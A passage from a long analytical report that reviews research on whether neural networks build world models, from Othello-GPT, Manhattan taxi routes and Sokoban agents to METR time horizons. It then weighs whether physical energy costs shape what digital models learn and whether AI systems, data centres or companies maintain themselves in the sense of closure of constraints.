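Researchers who look inside networks often use "world model" in a weaker sense than this report does. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines it as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the current hidden state of whatever produced the data. In this report, a world model must also include information about what actions would do.

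### Game boards and hidden states

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. A square can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random but legal games, each written as a list of squares, without giving it the board or the rules.

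Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation doesn't explain this. When Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the rate rose only to 0.02%.

Their best probe misread 1.7% of squares, against about 26% in an untrained network. They then changed the activations x so that the probe would report a board B′ that differed in one square:

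x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α is the step size. This is gradient descent again, applied to the activations instead of the weights. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, so the network was using the information the probe had found.

Simpler, linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why. The network records each square as "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player to move, but the earlier probes were trained to detect black and white. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers tested for the wrong encoding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) objects that probing can't measure how meaningful the overall structure is. Its own method matched moves to places on the board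 without labelled examples, in some cases with 99% accuracy.

The moves in an Othello game fully determine the board, but most of the world is uncertain. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested networks on symbols from a process whose state they couldn't see. Suppose the process has three possible states, A, B and C. A produces a certain symbol 80% of the time, while B and C each produce it 10% of the time. An observer who thinks the three states equally likely and then sees that symbol should assign 80% to A and 10% each to B and C. These three probabilities can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and each new symbol moves the point. For one process, the points an ideal observer could reach form a fractal, and a two-dimensional projection of the trained network's activations closely resembled it.

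This is much richer than the single unchanging belief that an observer can attribute to a doorstop. We would also expect it from the argument from prediction loss, and the loss was lower when the match to the ideal shape was closer.

### A map with impossible streets

Accurate predictions don't always come from an accurate model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random doesn't represent the board at all, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

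Their main experiment used routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes varied to allow for changes in traffic, and a third on random walks. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal. The first network found the shortest route for 97% of journeys that weren't in its training data.

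Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks' outputs fitted a single map. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination should have exactly the same legal continuations. Even the random-walk network passed this "compression" test in only half of the cases. When the researchers drew the map that its routes implied, it contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Random errors didn't explain these flaws, since adding errors to true routes at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

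Because of these flaws, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when random legal turns replaced 1% of its choices. Language models had a similar weakness. GPT-4, now an old model, solved every seating puzzle that had a fully specified answer, but its compression score on such puzzles was 0.21 out of 1.

### The map inside the network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the encoded position to another intersection one turn from the destination, the network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with none without the change.

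The network also represented where turns lead. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the code for one intersection, supplied a turn, and checked which intersection's code grew most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. This representation is closer to a world model in the full sense than a record of the current board is, because it includes the effects of actions. A separate internal compass pointed towards the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

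The mistakes occurred because the network lost track of the current intersection. It stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their codes overlap. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the code for a different one can become stronger, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there. Many of these mix-ups don't cause an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

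This also changes how to interpret the compression test. In 94 of the 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network failed the test even though its activations placed both routes at the same, correct intersection. It failed because the continuations led it into situations where it lost track of its position. An outside observer can easily mistake this kind of failure for a sign of a bad map.

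The position signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of the situations in training but 5.4% in the test. The third position predicts this. The detours allow a more direct comparison with the second position, because they force the network to continue from turns it didn't choose. Beckmann and colleagues found that a forced turn disturbed the internal map no more than an unforced one. Repeated detours did harm by taking the taxi into situations that were rare in training.

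Their defence of the network doesn't apply to the two networks trained on shortest routes, which had poor internal maps. The table combines both teams' results.

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours | Intersections identifiable from activations with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Varied shortest routes | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
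| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

All three networks learned passively and had the same training objective, so passivity can't explain why one had a much better map. The random-walk network was trained on about three times as many routes as the second network, which was the same size, and this may account for part of the gap. But the content of the routes probably matters more, because random walks constantly include what follows a wrong turn and shortest routes never do.

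The training objective also affects how many streets can be recovered from a network. Using smaller networks trained on random walks, Beckmann and colleagues recovered 82% of streets when the network had learned only to predict the next turn, and 95% when it had also learned to predict its own next internal state.

Training data had a similar effect in Othello. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random games did well on their tests of what it had learned about the board, while one trained on championship games, whose players were trying to win, did badly. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, because there were well over a hundred times as many random games.

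Much of this is compatible with the second position. Random turns reveal causes just as pushing a barometer's needle on random days would, and Pezzulo and colleagues already allowed that sufficiently varied data might make agency unnecessary. An agent that drove for itself would also have got lost, and so practised in situations that the passive network rarely saw. Acting is therefore a good way to get the right data, but the learner apparently doesn't have to be the one that acts.

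### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder case for the third position. The researchers trained a network on simulated planets orbiting a sun, and it predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a few examples to report the gravitational force on a planet. A network that modelled the orbits in Newton's way should have learned this easily. But this network's answers were poor, and the laws of gravity that best fitted them were nonsensical and differed from one set of solar systems to another.

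The original training never required the network to predict force. It also left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a simple orbit that geometric rules like Kepler's were enough to predict. The network therefore failed at something its training hadn't tested. But the second position also predicts this failure, because the network had never pushed a planet. Newton hadn't pushed one either, though he had handled many objects on Earth.

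Some information about gravity was nevertheless present in the network's predictions. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a planet's positions at short, equal intervals Δt, its acceleration is approximately

(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

Someone could therefore take two known positions and the network's prediction of the third, calculate the acceleration, and look for a law. The network had learned enough to make this possible, but it didn't use that knowledge when its task changed. This is a limit on what a network learns from prediction. The selection theorems don't exclude it, because they concern the tasks an agent is competent at, not how easily it learns new ones.

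Vafa and colleagues found a related bias in Othello. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled games, and checked how it labelled others. Games that reach the same board should receive the same label. The networks tended instead to group boards by their legal next moves, the distinction on which they had been scored in training. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, which also had an accurate map. A bias towards legal moves therefore doesn't show that a network fails to represent the differences between states with the same legal moves.

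### Networks that learn by acting

An agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses its own actions and sees what follows. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers hadn't given it a component for predicting what its actions would do.

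Bush and colleagues used probes to look for concepts that a planner would need in an agent's activations, and followed how plans formed there. When they altered those plans, the agent's behaviour changed. The agent appeared to search from both ends of the problem at once, and it began to form plans at about the same stage of training as it began to benefit from extra time to think.

This shows that learning by acting can produce a forward-looking internal model, but not that acting was necessary. Short-sighted moves do badly in Sokoban, so the third position also predicts planning. The agent also has no more at stake than the taxi network, because when it traps a box it loses reward but the program keeps running.

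Researchers could separate the two positions by recording everything an acting agent sees and does, training a second network passively on that record, and testing both in situations that neither had met. If the acting agent had the better model, that would support the second position. The results so far don't include such a comparison, but they show that a network can learn a detailed and usable map without acting or maintaining itself.

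### Competence at longer tasks

The networks in these experiments operate in tiny environments. We could infer more about today's leading AI systems from the selection theorems if those systems were competent at long and varied tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this competence with a "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time people need for software tasks at which a model has a 50% success rate.

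In METR's earlier results, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated those results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). They added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. However, multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor doesn't add the same difficulty each time. Fithian's analysis of 228 tasks suggests that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

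These results show considerable competence, but they don't fit directly into the theorems. A model that completes half of its tasks may have no chance at the rest, which the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't allow. Nayebi's does, but if the best possible agent always succeeds, completing half the tasks means an average regret of 0.5. An agent would average the same regret by tossing a coin to choose between two bets, one certain to succeed and the other certain to fail. Completing long programming tasks is a reason to expect a substantial world model because an agent without one would be unlikely to do it, but a 50% success rate alone doesn't show how unlikely.

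Newsroom America also describes weaker results on work that calls for judgement, which offers some evidence about the source of the pressure. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models had reached "borderline above the bar", and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily reward a program that passes its tests, but they have no comparable check on whether a research idea is good. An agent can write files, run code and see the results whether it is fixing a program or designing an evaluation. The gap therefore seems more likely to come from the difficulty of scoring the work than from a lack of practice at acting, though work that calls for judgement may simply be harder.

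## Whether physical energy costs reach what a digital model has learned

Engineers design computers so that a chip's physical details make almost no difference to what it computes, and this also prevents most of what a network has learned from affecting its energy use. That limits one way that physics, besides training, might push a network towards an accurate model. Still and colleagues derived a bound showing that a system driven by a changing signal wastes at least an amount of energy proportional to the memory it keeps that doesn't help it predict the signal. AI hardware wastes a lot of energy, and if some of that waste depended on what the network had wrong, its errors would carry a physical penalty whatever the training objective was.

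### How circuits keep noise out

A circuit could represent the number 0.7 as 0.7 volts. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) explains why computers don't work this way, using the example of a chain of components. Each component should pass on a voltage unchanged, but adds a small error. If 0.7 volts becomes 0.71, no later component can detect the mistake, because 0.71 volts is also a valid signal. The errors build up, so longer chains give worse results.

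Digital circuits use only two values, 0 and 1, and hold outputs to a stricter standard than inputs. In one of the lecture's examples, a gate (a component that performs one logical step) sends a 0 as 0.5 volts or less but accepts anything up to 1 volt as a 0. It sends a 1 as 3.5 volts or more but accepts anything from 3 volts up. These half-volt gaps are called noise margins. If a 0 leaves one gate at 0.5 volts and picks up 0.4 volts of noise on the wire, the next gate receives 0.9 volts, treats it as a 0, and sends out its own clean signal, so the noise goes no further.

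Restoring the signal requires amplification. In this example, inputs from 1 to 3 volts have to produce outputs from 0.5 to 3.5 volts, so somewhere in that range the output must change faster than the input. The power supply provides the energy for this. According to the University of Washington's *Paradigms underlying digital computation*, the voltages are huge compared with the noise, and circuits restore them at every logical step.

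Stored bits can also flip while nobody is using them, so memory designers add error correction. The simplest scheme stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote. Real memories use codes that need fewer extra bits.

### The same weights on different chips

Software also needs a fixed description of what the hardware will do. A processor's instruction set provides one by specifying the result of each instruction but not the physical process that produces it. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) describes the instruction set as the boundary between software and hardware. Because of this boundary, an operator can copy a model's weights to another machine and run the same model there.

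The copies' outputs may still differ slightly, because computers round numbers and chips that do a long sum in different orders can get different answers. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the next number after 1 that can be stored is about 1.0078. If a chip adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1.

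Small rounding differences can change a model's answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always using the most probable next word. Across the combinations, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding error can change which one the model outputs, and that word affects the rest of the answer. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

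*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that a small model gave exactly the same text in two 16-bit formats for only 41% of prompts, but repeating a run in the same format always reproduced the text. The variation between formats comes from rounding rules, which are part of the digital specification, and not from heat or noise in the circuits. Rounding errors also don't tend to make answers more accurate.

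### Whether a false answer uses more electricity

A language model's answer can change from true to false without any change in the energy used to produce it. The network handles only numbers, and a separate list matches each number to a word. Suppose someone swaps the entries for "Paris" and "Rome" in that list and asks where the Eiffel Tower is. The network does exactly the same arithmetic as before, and the processor uses no more electricity, but the answer on the screen is now "Rome".

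Still and colleagues' bound wouldn't distinguish the two answers either, because it measures memory and prediction by correlation. A forecaster who is always wrong about rain gives as much information about tomorrow's weather as one who is always right, since a listener can reverse the forecasts.

Energy use depends on the numbers in a calculation. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied matrices of the same size on the same GPU and found that its power draw varied by up to 67% with the values in them. So a network's contents do affect how much electricity it uses. But the effect depends on the pattern of bits, for instance how many circuits have to switch between 0 and 1, and the example of Paris and Rome shows that the same pattern can express a truth or a falsehood.

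### The energy cost of a useless gigabyte

Landauer's principle gives the minimum heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, or about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Still and colleagues' bound has the same scale, because it charges kT for each nat of useless memory and one bit is ln 2 nats. A gigabyte is 8 × 10⁹ bits, so if none of it helps with prediction, the bound requires a waste of at least

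8 × 10⁹ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules

For comparison, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the energy used to answer text prompts to Google's Gemini assistant. The median prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. The AI processors used 58% of this, and idle machines kept ready for extra demand used about 10%. The figure excludes training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given a similar figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, still relied on both figures in late October 2026.

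The prompt therefore used nearly 40 trillion times as much energy as the bound requires for the useless gigabyte. The bound applies each time the signal changes, but even if that happened a billion times a second for ten seconds, the minimum would be 0.23 joules, or less than 0.03% of the energy for the prompt. This calculation also assumes that the bound applies to the whole gigabyte, when it covers only information about a signal that is currently driving the system. It requires no energy for old facts in a file that nothing is changing.

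*Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) gives rough estimates of the energy per token for a model with 65 billion parameters. The minimum figure assumes that each arithmetic operation erases 16 bits.

| What the energy is for | Joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin (Landauer's limit) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| A gigabyte of useless memory, counted once (Still bound) | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
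| One token, if every erased bit cost only Landauer's limit | about 10⁻⁸ |
| One token on current hardware | about 1 |
| Idle machines, per median Gemini prompt | about 72 |
| The whole of a median Gemini prompt | 864 |

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the gap between AI hardware and the thermodynamic limit much higher, at a factor of 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. It counts the roughly 10¹² arithmetic operations behind each token as waste, whereas Tkachenko assumed a large number of operations when calculating the minimum. Still and colleagues concluded that a system with memory has to predict if it operates at maximal efficiency, and on either estimate AI hardware is nowhere near that efficient.

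According to *Photons = Tokens*, a modern logic gate dissipates between a thousand and a million times Landauer's limit each time it switches. This is partly because reliable digital circuits need signals far stronger than the noise. The dissipation makes the Still bound negligible by comparison, and part of it comes from keeping computation independent of the underlying physics. The bound still holds, but it has no noticeable effect on what a digital network learns.

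### One energy budget in cells and flies

A bacterium must use some of the energy it takes in for sensing, memory and repair. *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation* estimates how much energy bacteria use to sense and follow chemical signals. Responding and adapting to one sudden change in the signal took about 10% of the energy needed to keep the sensing apparatus running over the same period. That is a noticeable amount of energy that the cell can't use to pump ions or make proteins.

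Fruit flies provide more direct evidence. According to *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, flies that had learned to associate two stimuli died 20% faster than other flies when researchers starved them. Starved flies stop forming the long-term memories that take a lot of energy. Flies also have a kind of memory that takes less energy, but it usually fades within four days. Plaçais, de Tredern and colleagues (2017), in *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body*, found that flies doubled their sugar intake early in the formation of a long-term memory. A rise in energy use in the fly's main memory centre was both necessary and sufficient for a long-term memory to form.

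A fly probably uses as much energy to form a false memory as a true one. But if a remembered smell leads to food, the fly can regain the energy it used, and if it doesn't, the fly has less energy left to survive on. A chatbot's useless memories don't reduce its supply of electricity in this way.

Even in cells, though, better prediction doesn't necessarily save energy. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) modelled receptors that follow a rising and falling chemical signal. In the model, the receptors predicted best when they responded at about the rate at which the signal changed, and they released the most heat at roughly the same rate. A cell that needs good predictions may therefore have to waste more energy to get them. The benefit of accuracy then comes from what it lets the cell do, such as find food.

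### Where energy costs get through

Energy affects AI systems more through the size and design of models. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. They attribute a 1.4-fold saving to better use of the machines, which needn't change what a model has learned, and a 23-fold saving to improvements in the models themselves.

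Three of the methods they describe could affect what a model learns or retains:

- A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the largest model that the researchers ran for more than a few steps has 1.2 trillion parameters but uses only 58 billion at a time.
- Quantisation stores or processes numbers with fewer bits.
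- Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, as Google does for its Flash models.

A smaller model has less room for rare facts, so pressure to save energy can determine which parts of the world the model represents. This pressure favours knowledge that many users need, and it may remove obscure truths as easily as obscure errors. Low numerical precision can also change a model's answers. Yuan and colleagues developed a compromise that stores weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, because using 32 bits for both takes more memory.

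Mistakes can also increase electricity use by making a task longer. An agent that misunderstands a program may write code that fails and then generate thousands of tokens fixing it. *Photons = Tokens* estimates that each output token takes between 0.0001 and 0.002 watt-hours, so 9,000 extra tokens would use at least 0.9 watt-hours, almost four times as much as the median Gemini prompt. But the link between accuracy and energy is unreliable, since a model that gives a confident false answer in one sentence uses less energy than one that works carefully towards a correct answer.

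Hardware faults break the separation more directly. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes faults that get past error-correcting codes and produce wrong results without warning, often because components are ageing or were made with defects. These errors can enter the weights. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent defects that may disturb training only under certain workloads, temperatures or voltages. In the simulations reported in *TrainSDC* (2026), faults in the calculations that determine which earlier words a network attends to did more lasting damage, while faults elsewhere often caused larger errors that soon faded.

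Hardware faults let the physical state of a chip affect what a network learns, but they don't push the network towards a better model of the world. Being wrong about chemistry, for example, doesn't make a network more likely to be corrupted by an ageing chip. Engineers can also protect training against faults, and the method in *TrainSDC* brought results close to those of training without them.

### Knowledge that dies with the chip

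Designers of analogue chips deliberately give up some of the separation. In one design, each weight is the conductance of a small electronic component, meaning how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, so the component multiplies the two numbers, and currents that meet on a wire add up. The chip doesn't have to fetch the weights from a separate memory, which could save a lot of energy. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) reports that moving data between a processor and off-chip memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic.

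No two analogue chips are exactly alike, so a network trained on one may depend on that chip's peculiarities, and its weights may be useless on another. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called this "mortal computation" in 2022, because what the network has learned is lost when the hardware fails. People would have to train a replacement chip, perhaps by having it imitate the old one before the old one failed. Ordinary digital computation is "immortal" in the sense that people can keep copying the weights to new machines.

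Ororbia and Friston argue that intelligent behaviour is closely linked to persisting in an environment that could destroy the system, and that artificial general intelligence may need hardware for mortal computation. Drawing on the free energy principle, they also claim that a system that makes the best possible inferences is thermodynamically efficient, and vice versa. If so, a poor model of the world would make a mortal computer waste energy. They restrict this claim to systems whose own physical dynamics carry out the inference. An ordinary computer that simulates inference uses extra energy to move data in and out of memory.

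Tkachenko's analysis suggests that physical computation alone doesn't produce this effect. He describes a network in which each layer is connected to the next by something like a spring. If x is the actual state of a layer and x̂ is the state that the previous layer and the weights call for, the stored energy is

E = (κ/2) · Σ (x − x̂)²

where κ is the stiffness of the springs and the sum runs over all the layers. When the network runs freely and slowly, each layer settles into the state that the previous one calls for, and the springs relax apart from thermal jiggling. This happens whatever the weights are. A network with absurd weights therefore needs no more energy to run slowly than a well-trained one does.

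During training, someone also holds the output at the correct answer. If the weights would give a different answer, the springs stretch, and the stored energy is the network's error. Physical forces then push the weights towards better answers, but only because someone supplies the answers and holds them in place. Tkachenko also finds that learning takes at least a few kT of energy per parameter, however slowly it happens, whereas running the network can in principle take none. His figures leave out the energy needed to keep the weights in place afterwards.

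Mortality in Hinton's sense is also different from self-maintenance. An analogue chip that recognises birdsong would lose its knowledge if it burned out, but recognising birds correctly doesn't help prevent that. The chip would fail the "existential condition" from the debate about artificial consciousness for the same reason. Mortality does mean that the system has no backup. If a robot ran on such a chip and had to protect it and find its own power, a bad mistake could destroy everything the robot had learned, whereas the owner of a digital robot could load a saved copy of the weights into a new body.

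### Thermodynamic selection or human choice

Companies prefer models that use less energy, and one could describe this as thermodynamic selection, in which wasteful models die out as wasteful cells do. The comparison is strongest where the limit is physical. A data centre can't draw more power than its connection allows, whatever the price of electricity, and each GPU has its own power limit. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) finds that when current GPUs run at that limit, the energy a calculation uses determines how long it takes.

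But people still decide how to respond even to a physical limit. *Joule is FLOP* describes a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which on one recent GPU was about 5% faster on average than the best routine in the chip maker's library. Engineers can adopt it without changing anything the model has learned. They could also choose a smaller model, limit the length of answers, or build another data centre.

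Prices can also change when energy use doesn't. If a government doubled the price of electricity through a tax, each model would use as much energy as before, but companies would have more reason to choose small ones. *Photons = Tokens* points out that some ways of making AI cheaper don't reduce its energy use. A bacterium has no equivalent of a tax or a discount, because the amount of ATP it needs to pump an ion doesn't depend on anyone's decisions.

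The price of energy also gives a company little reason to care about accuracy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys the electricity for about 42,000 median Gemini prompts. If false answers lead one customer to cancel a $20 subscription, the company loses enough to buy electricity for more than 800,000 prompts. What customers want is therefore a much stronger reason to make the model accurate than the electricity bill is.

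The price of energy therefore seems better described as a consideration in human choices than as a form of thermodynamic selection. Competition could still eliminate companies whose models cost too much to run, even if nobody intended it, and this would be real selection. But it would act on a company's total costs and income, so a company with an inefficient model could survive if customers paid enough for the answers.

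## Which system maintains itself when a model depends on data centres and companies

If customers pay enough to keep a company with an inefficient model in business, the company may be maintaining itself even though the model isn't. The self-maintaining system could therefore be larger than the model. To find it, we can start with the weights and work outwards, asking whether each candidate's own activity produces the conditions it needs, whether the candidate would end if that activity failed, and where its boundary lies.

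### Closure of constraints

Almost everything affects its own conditions a little, so the test needs to be stricter. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) provides such a test with the closure of constraints, the idea behind Nave's argument about organisms. A constraint channels a process but stays the same while the process lasts. Blood vessels direct oxygen to the tissues and enzymes speed up reactions, and neither gets used up. Over longer periods, constraints do wear out. One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that makes or repairs the first. Enzymes, for example, depend on ribosomes, the cell structures that assemble proteins.

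A set of constraints is closed if every member depends on another member and helps to produce another member, and if the set can't be split into two closed sets. Montévil and Mossio illustrate this with five constraints, three of which form a loop. The fourth supports the loop without depending on it, and the fifth depends on the loop but doesn't help to produce it. Only the three in the loop make up the system. A closed system can therefore take in energy and rely on outside supports, as every organism does. A car isn't closed, as *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) points out, because its cylinders channel burning fuel into motion that doesn't build cylinders.

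A cycle of processes isn't enough either. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, discuss the water cycle, in which rain feeds rivers and evaporation brings more rain. The slope of the ground channels the water, but the cycle doesn't produce the slope. Rivers do carve their beds, but the cycle would continue if they didn't. Candle flames are more controversial, because a flame vaporises its own fuel and draws in oxygen. Mossio and Bich think a flame produces at most one constraint, which is too few for closure. *A Matter of Time* (2026) also excludes flames, because they don't produce and repair the constraints that sustain them.

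The table applies the three tests to each candidate.

| Candidate | Does its activity produce the conditions it needs? | Does it end if that activity fails? | Where is its boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No. They have no activity of their own | No, as long as one copy remains | Around the numbers, wherever copies exist |
| Running copy | No. It uses chips and power that it doesn't produce | Yes, but an operator can start another | Around one process, often spread over several machines |
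| Agent program | Partly. It can rewrite its notes and perhaps its code | It stops working, but its files remain | Unclear. It may or may not include the model it calls |
| Data centre | Partly. It cools and monitors its machines, but people repair them | Yes, gradually | Around the building, if we leave out staff and suppliers |
| Company | Largely, through its staff | Usually, unless outsiders support it | In law and accounts, though other firms do some of its upkeep |
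| Economy of suppliers and customers | More fully than any one company | Yes, though it can lose any one AI company | No clear edge |

### From the weights to the agent program

The weights are a constraint in Montévil and Mossio's sense because they determine how an input becomes an output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. But they usually resemble a constraint that depends on the loop and doesn't help maintain it. Engineers and machines produce and store the weights, and the text the weights help generate goes to customers.

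A running copy of a model is more like a river. Its electrical activity flows through circuits it didn't build. That activity may wear the circuits slightly, but they would exist without it.

The agent program is a harder case. The OpenLife agents' text files guide their behaviour, and their behaviour rewrites the files. If such an agent could also rewrite its own code, the text files and the code would shape each other. This would look like closure, with the chips and the weights as outside supports. But an organism has to keep rebuilding its constraints because they decay, whereas the agent's files would stay as they were if it stopped rewriting them.

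Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, object to such loops for a related reason. They accept that memory, tools and feedback make language models more than static symbol manipulators, but argue that these loops don't regenerate the constraints that make them possible and still depend on computers, energy and training that others provide. They also warn that doubts about whether an artificial system is closed tend to return when someone describes it at a different level. For example, the agent's files may seem to sustain one another if we describe only the files, but not if we also consider what keeps the disk working.

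### A robot that replaces its own parts

None of this rules out a machine that maintains itself. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025) describes a hypothetical one, in reply to people who argue that AI can't be conscious because it isn't autopoietic. The robot runs on solar power and walks towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its parts together, so it falls apart without power. When it detects a fault in a leg, it orders a replacement, scans the new part to check that it is compatible, and installs it. It has three processors and can run on two while it replaces a faulty one. It also repairs the plastic shell that separates it from its surroundings.

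One objection is that the robot doesn't make its own parts. Schwitzgebel replies, much as Hintze does, that people can't make all their nutrients either, and adds that they sometimes order them online. The robot could also assemble a leg from three components, which would be a minimal kind of manufacturing.

Montévil and Mossio's definition suggests a better reply, because it makes a feature of a constraint depend directly on whatever controls the last step in producing that feature. A leg must be attached to carry a robot, so attachment is one of the features it needs, and the robot's arm performs the last step in attaching it. The leg's strength still depends on the factory, but a closed system may have outside supports. If the robot has two arms, each able to replace the other, its arms and legs could well form a closed set, because the arms attach the legs, and the legs carry the robot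 to the light that powers the electromagnets holding the arms in place.

Rubin and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully describe closure. Even if they are right, their argument wouldn't exclude the robot, which maintains itself by moving physical parts as well as by computing.

The robot seems to meet the self-maintenance premise, and its surroundings vary in ways that call for different responses. The direction of the light changes, and Schwitzgebel imagines deliveries of fake parts that would ruin the robot if it installed them. The arguments from persistence to modelling would therefore apply to it. On those arguments, the robot would have a reason to track light and recognise good spare parts, but not to understand chess or chemistry.

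Schwitzgebel thinks one could argue that even a desktop computer is minimally autopoietic, because it draws power, checks itself for errors, repels viruses and sometimes causes its owner to install new parts. Alternatively, one could treat the computer's electrical configuration as the system and the hardware as its environment. The second version seems too generous, because the electrical activity depends on hardware it doesn't produce, much as the water cycle depends on the ground. In the first version, the owner does the repairs, so if those repairs count as self-maintenance, the system that maintains itself must include the owner.

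### Data centres and companies

A data centre's cooling system protects the computers, and the computers can control the cooling. But when a pump or a processor breaks, a technician has to replace it, and without technicians the data centre runs down. If we include technicians in the self-maintaining system, we should also include the company that pays them and buys the replacement parts.

A company looks much more like a closed system. Its staff leave, its machines fail and its contracts expire, so it has to keep hiring, repairing and renegotiating. Its income pays for this work and depends on its staff, machines and contracts. Most companies would soon fail if they stopped this work, although investors can keep a loss-making company going for years.

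The biological idea of closure might also apply to a company. Mossio and Bich know of no clear examples of closure outside biology, but their doubt concerns systems without living parts. They accept that ecosystems might be closed, and a company also has living parts. People can leave a company and survive, which most cells in an animal can't do, but the parts contribute in a similar way. Montévil and Mossio note that a single cell usually has a negligible effect on the body, whereas a tissue made of many cells has a large one. Similarly, a big company can lose one engineer much more easily than a whole team.

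The company's boundary is less clear. It may rent its data centres from another firm, and it depends on chip makers, power companies and customers. Montévil and Mossio recommend looking for the largest set of mutually dependent constraints. The heart and lungs depend on each other, for example, but only the whole organism is closed. By that rule, an AI company might be only one part of a closed system that includes the whole economy.

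They avoid this result for looser partnerships. If some members of a group hunt and others cook, each depends on the other, but the dependence on hunting is indirect because further steps come between the hunting and the group's upkeep. The hunters and cooks therefore don't form one closed system in the strict sense. Many of a company's relations with its customers seem similar, since a payment goes through many steps before it helps repair anything.

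For closer partnerships, such as symbiosis between two cells, the proposed method counts the dependencies K(V) inside a volume of space V that starts small within one cell and grows. The count rises quickly inside the cell, levels off at its edge, and rises again when the volume reaches the second cell. In a data centre, the count would behave oddly, jumping mainly when the volume took in a technician, whose body contains far more of these dependencies than the building does. The method suits companies even less well, because contracts and payments link parts that are far apart.

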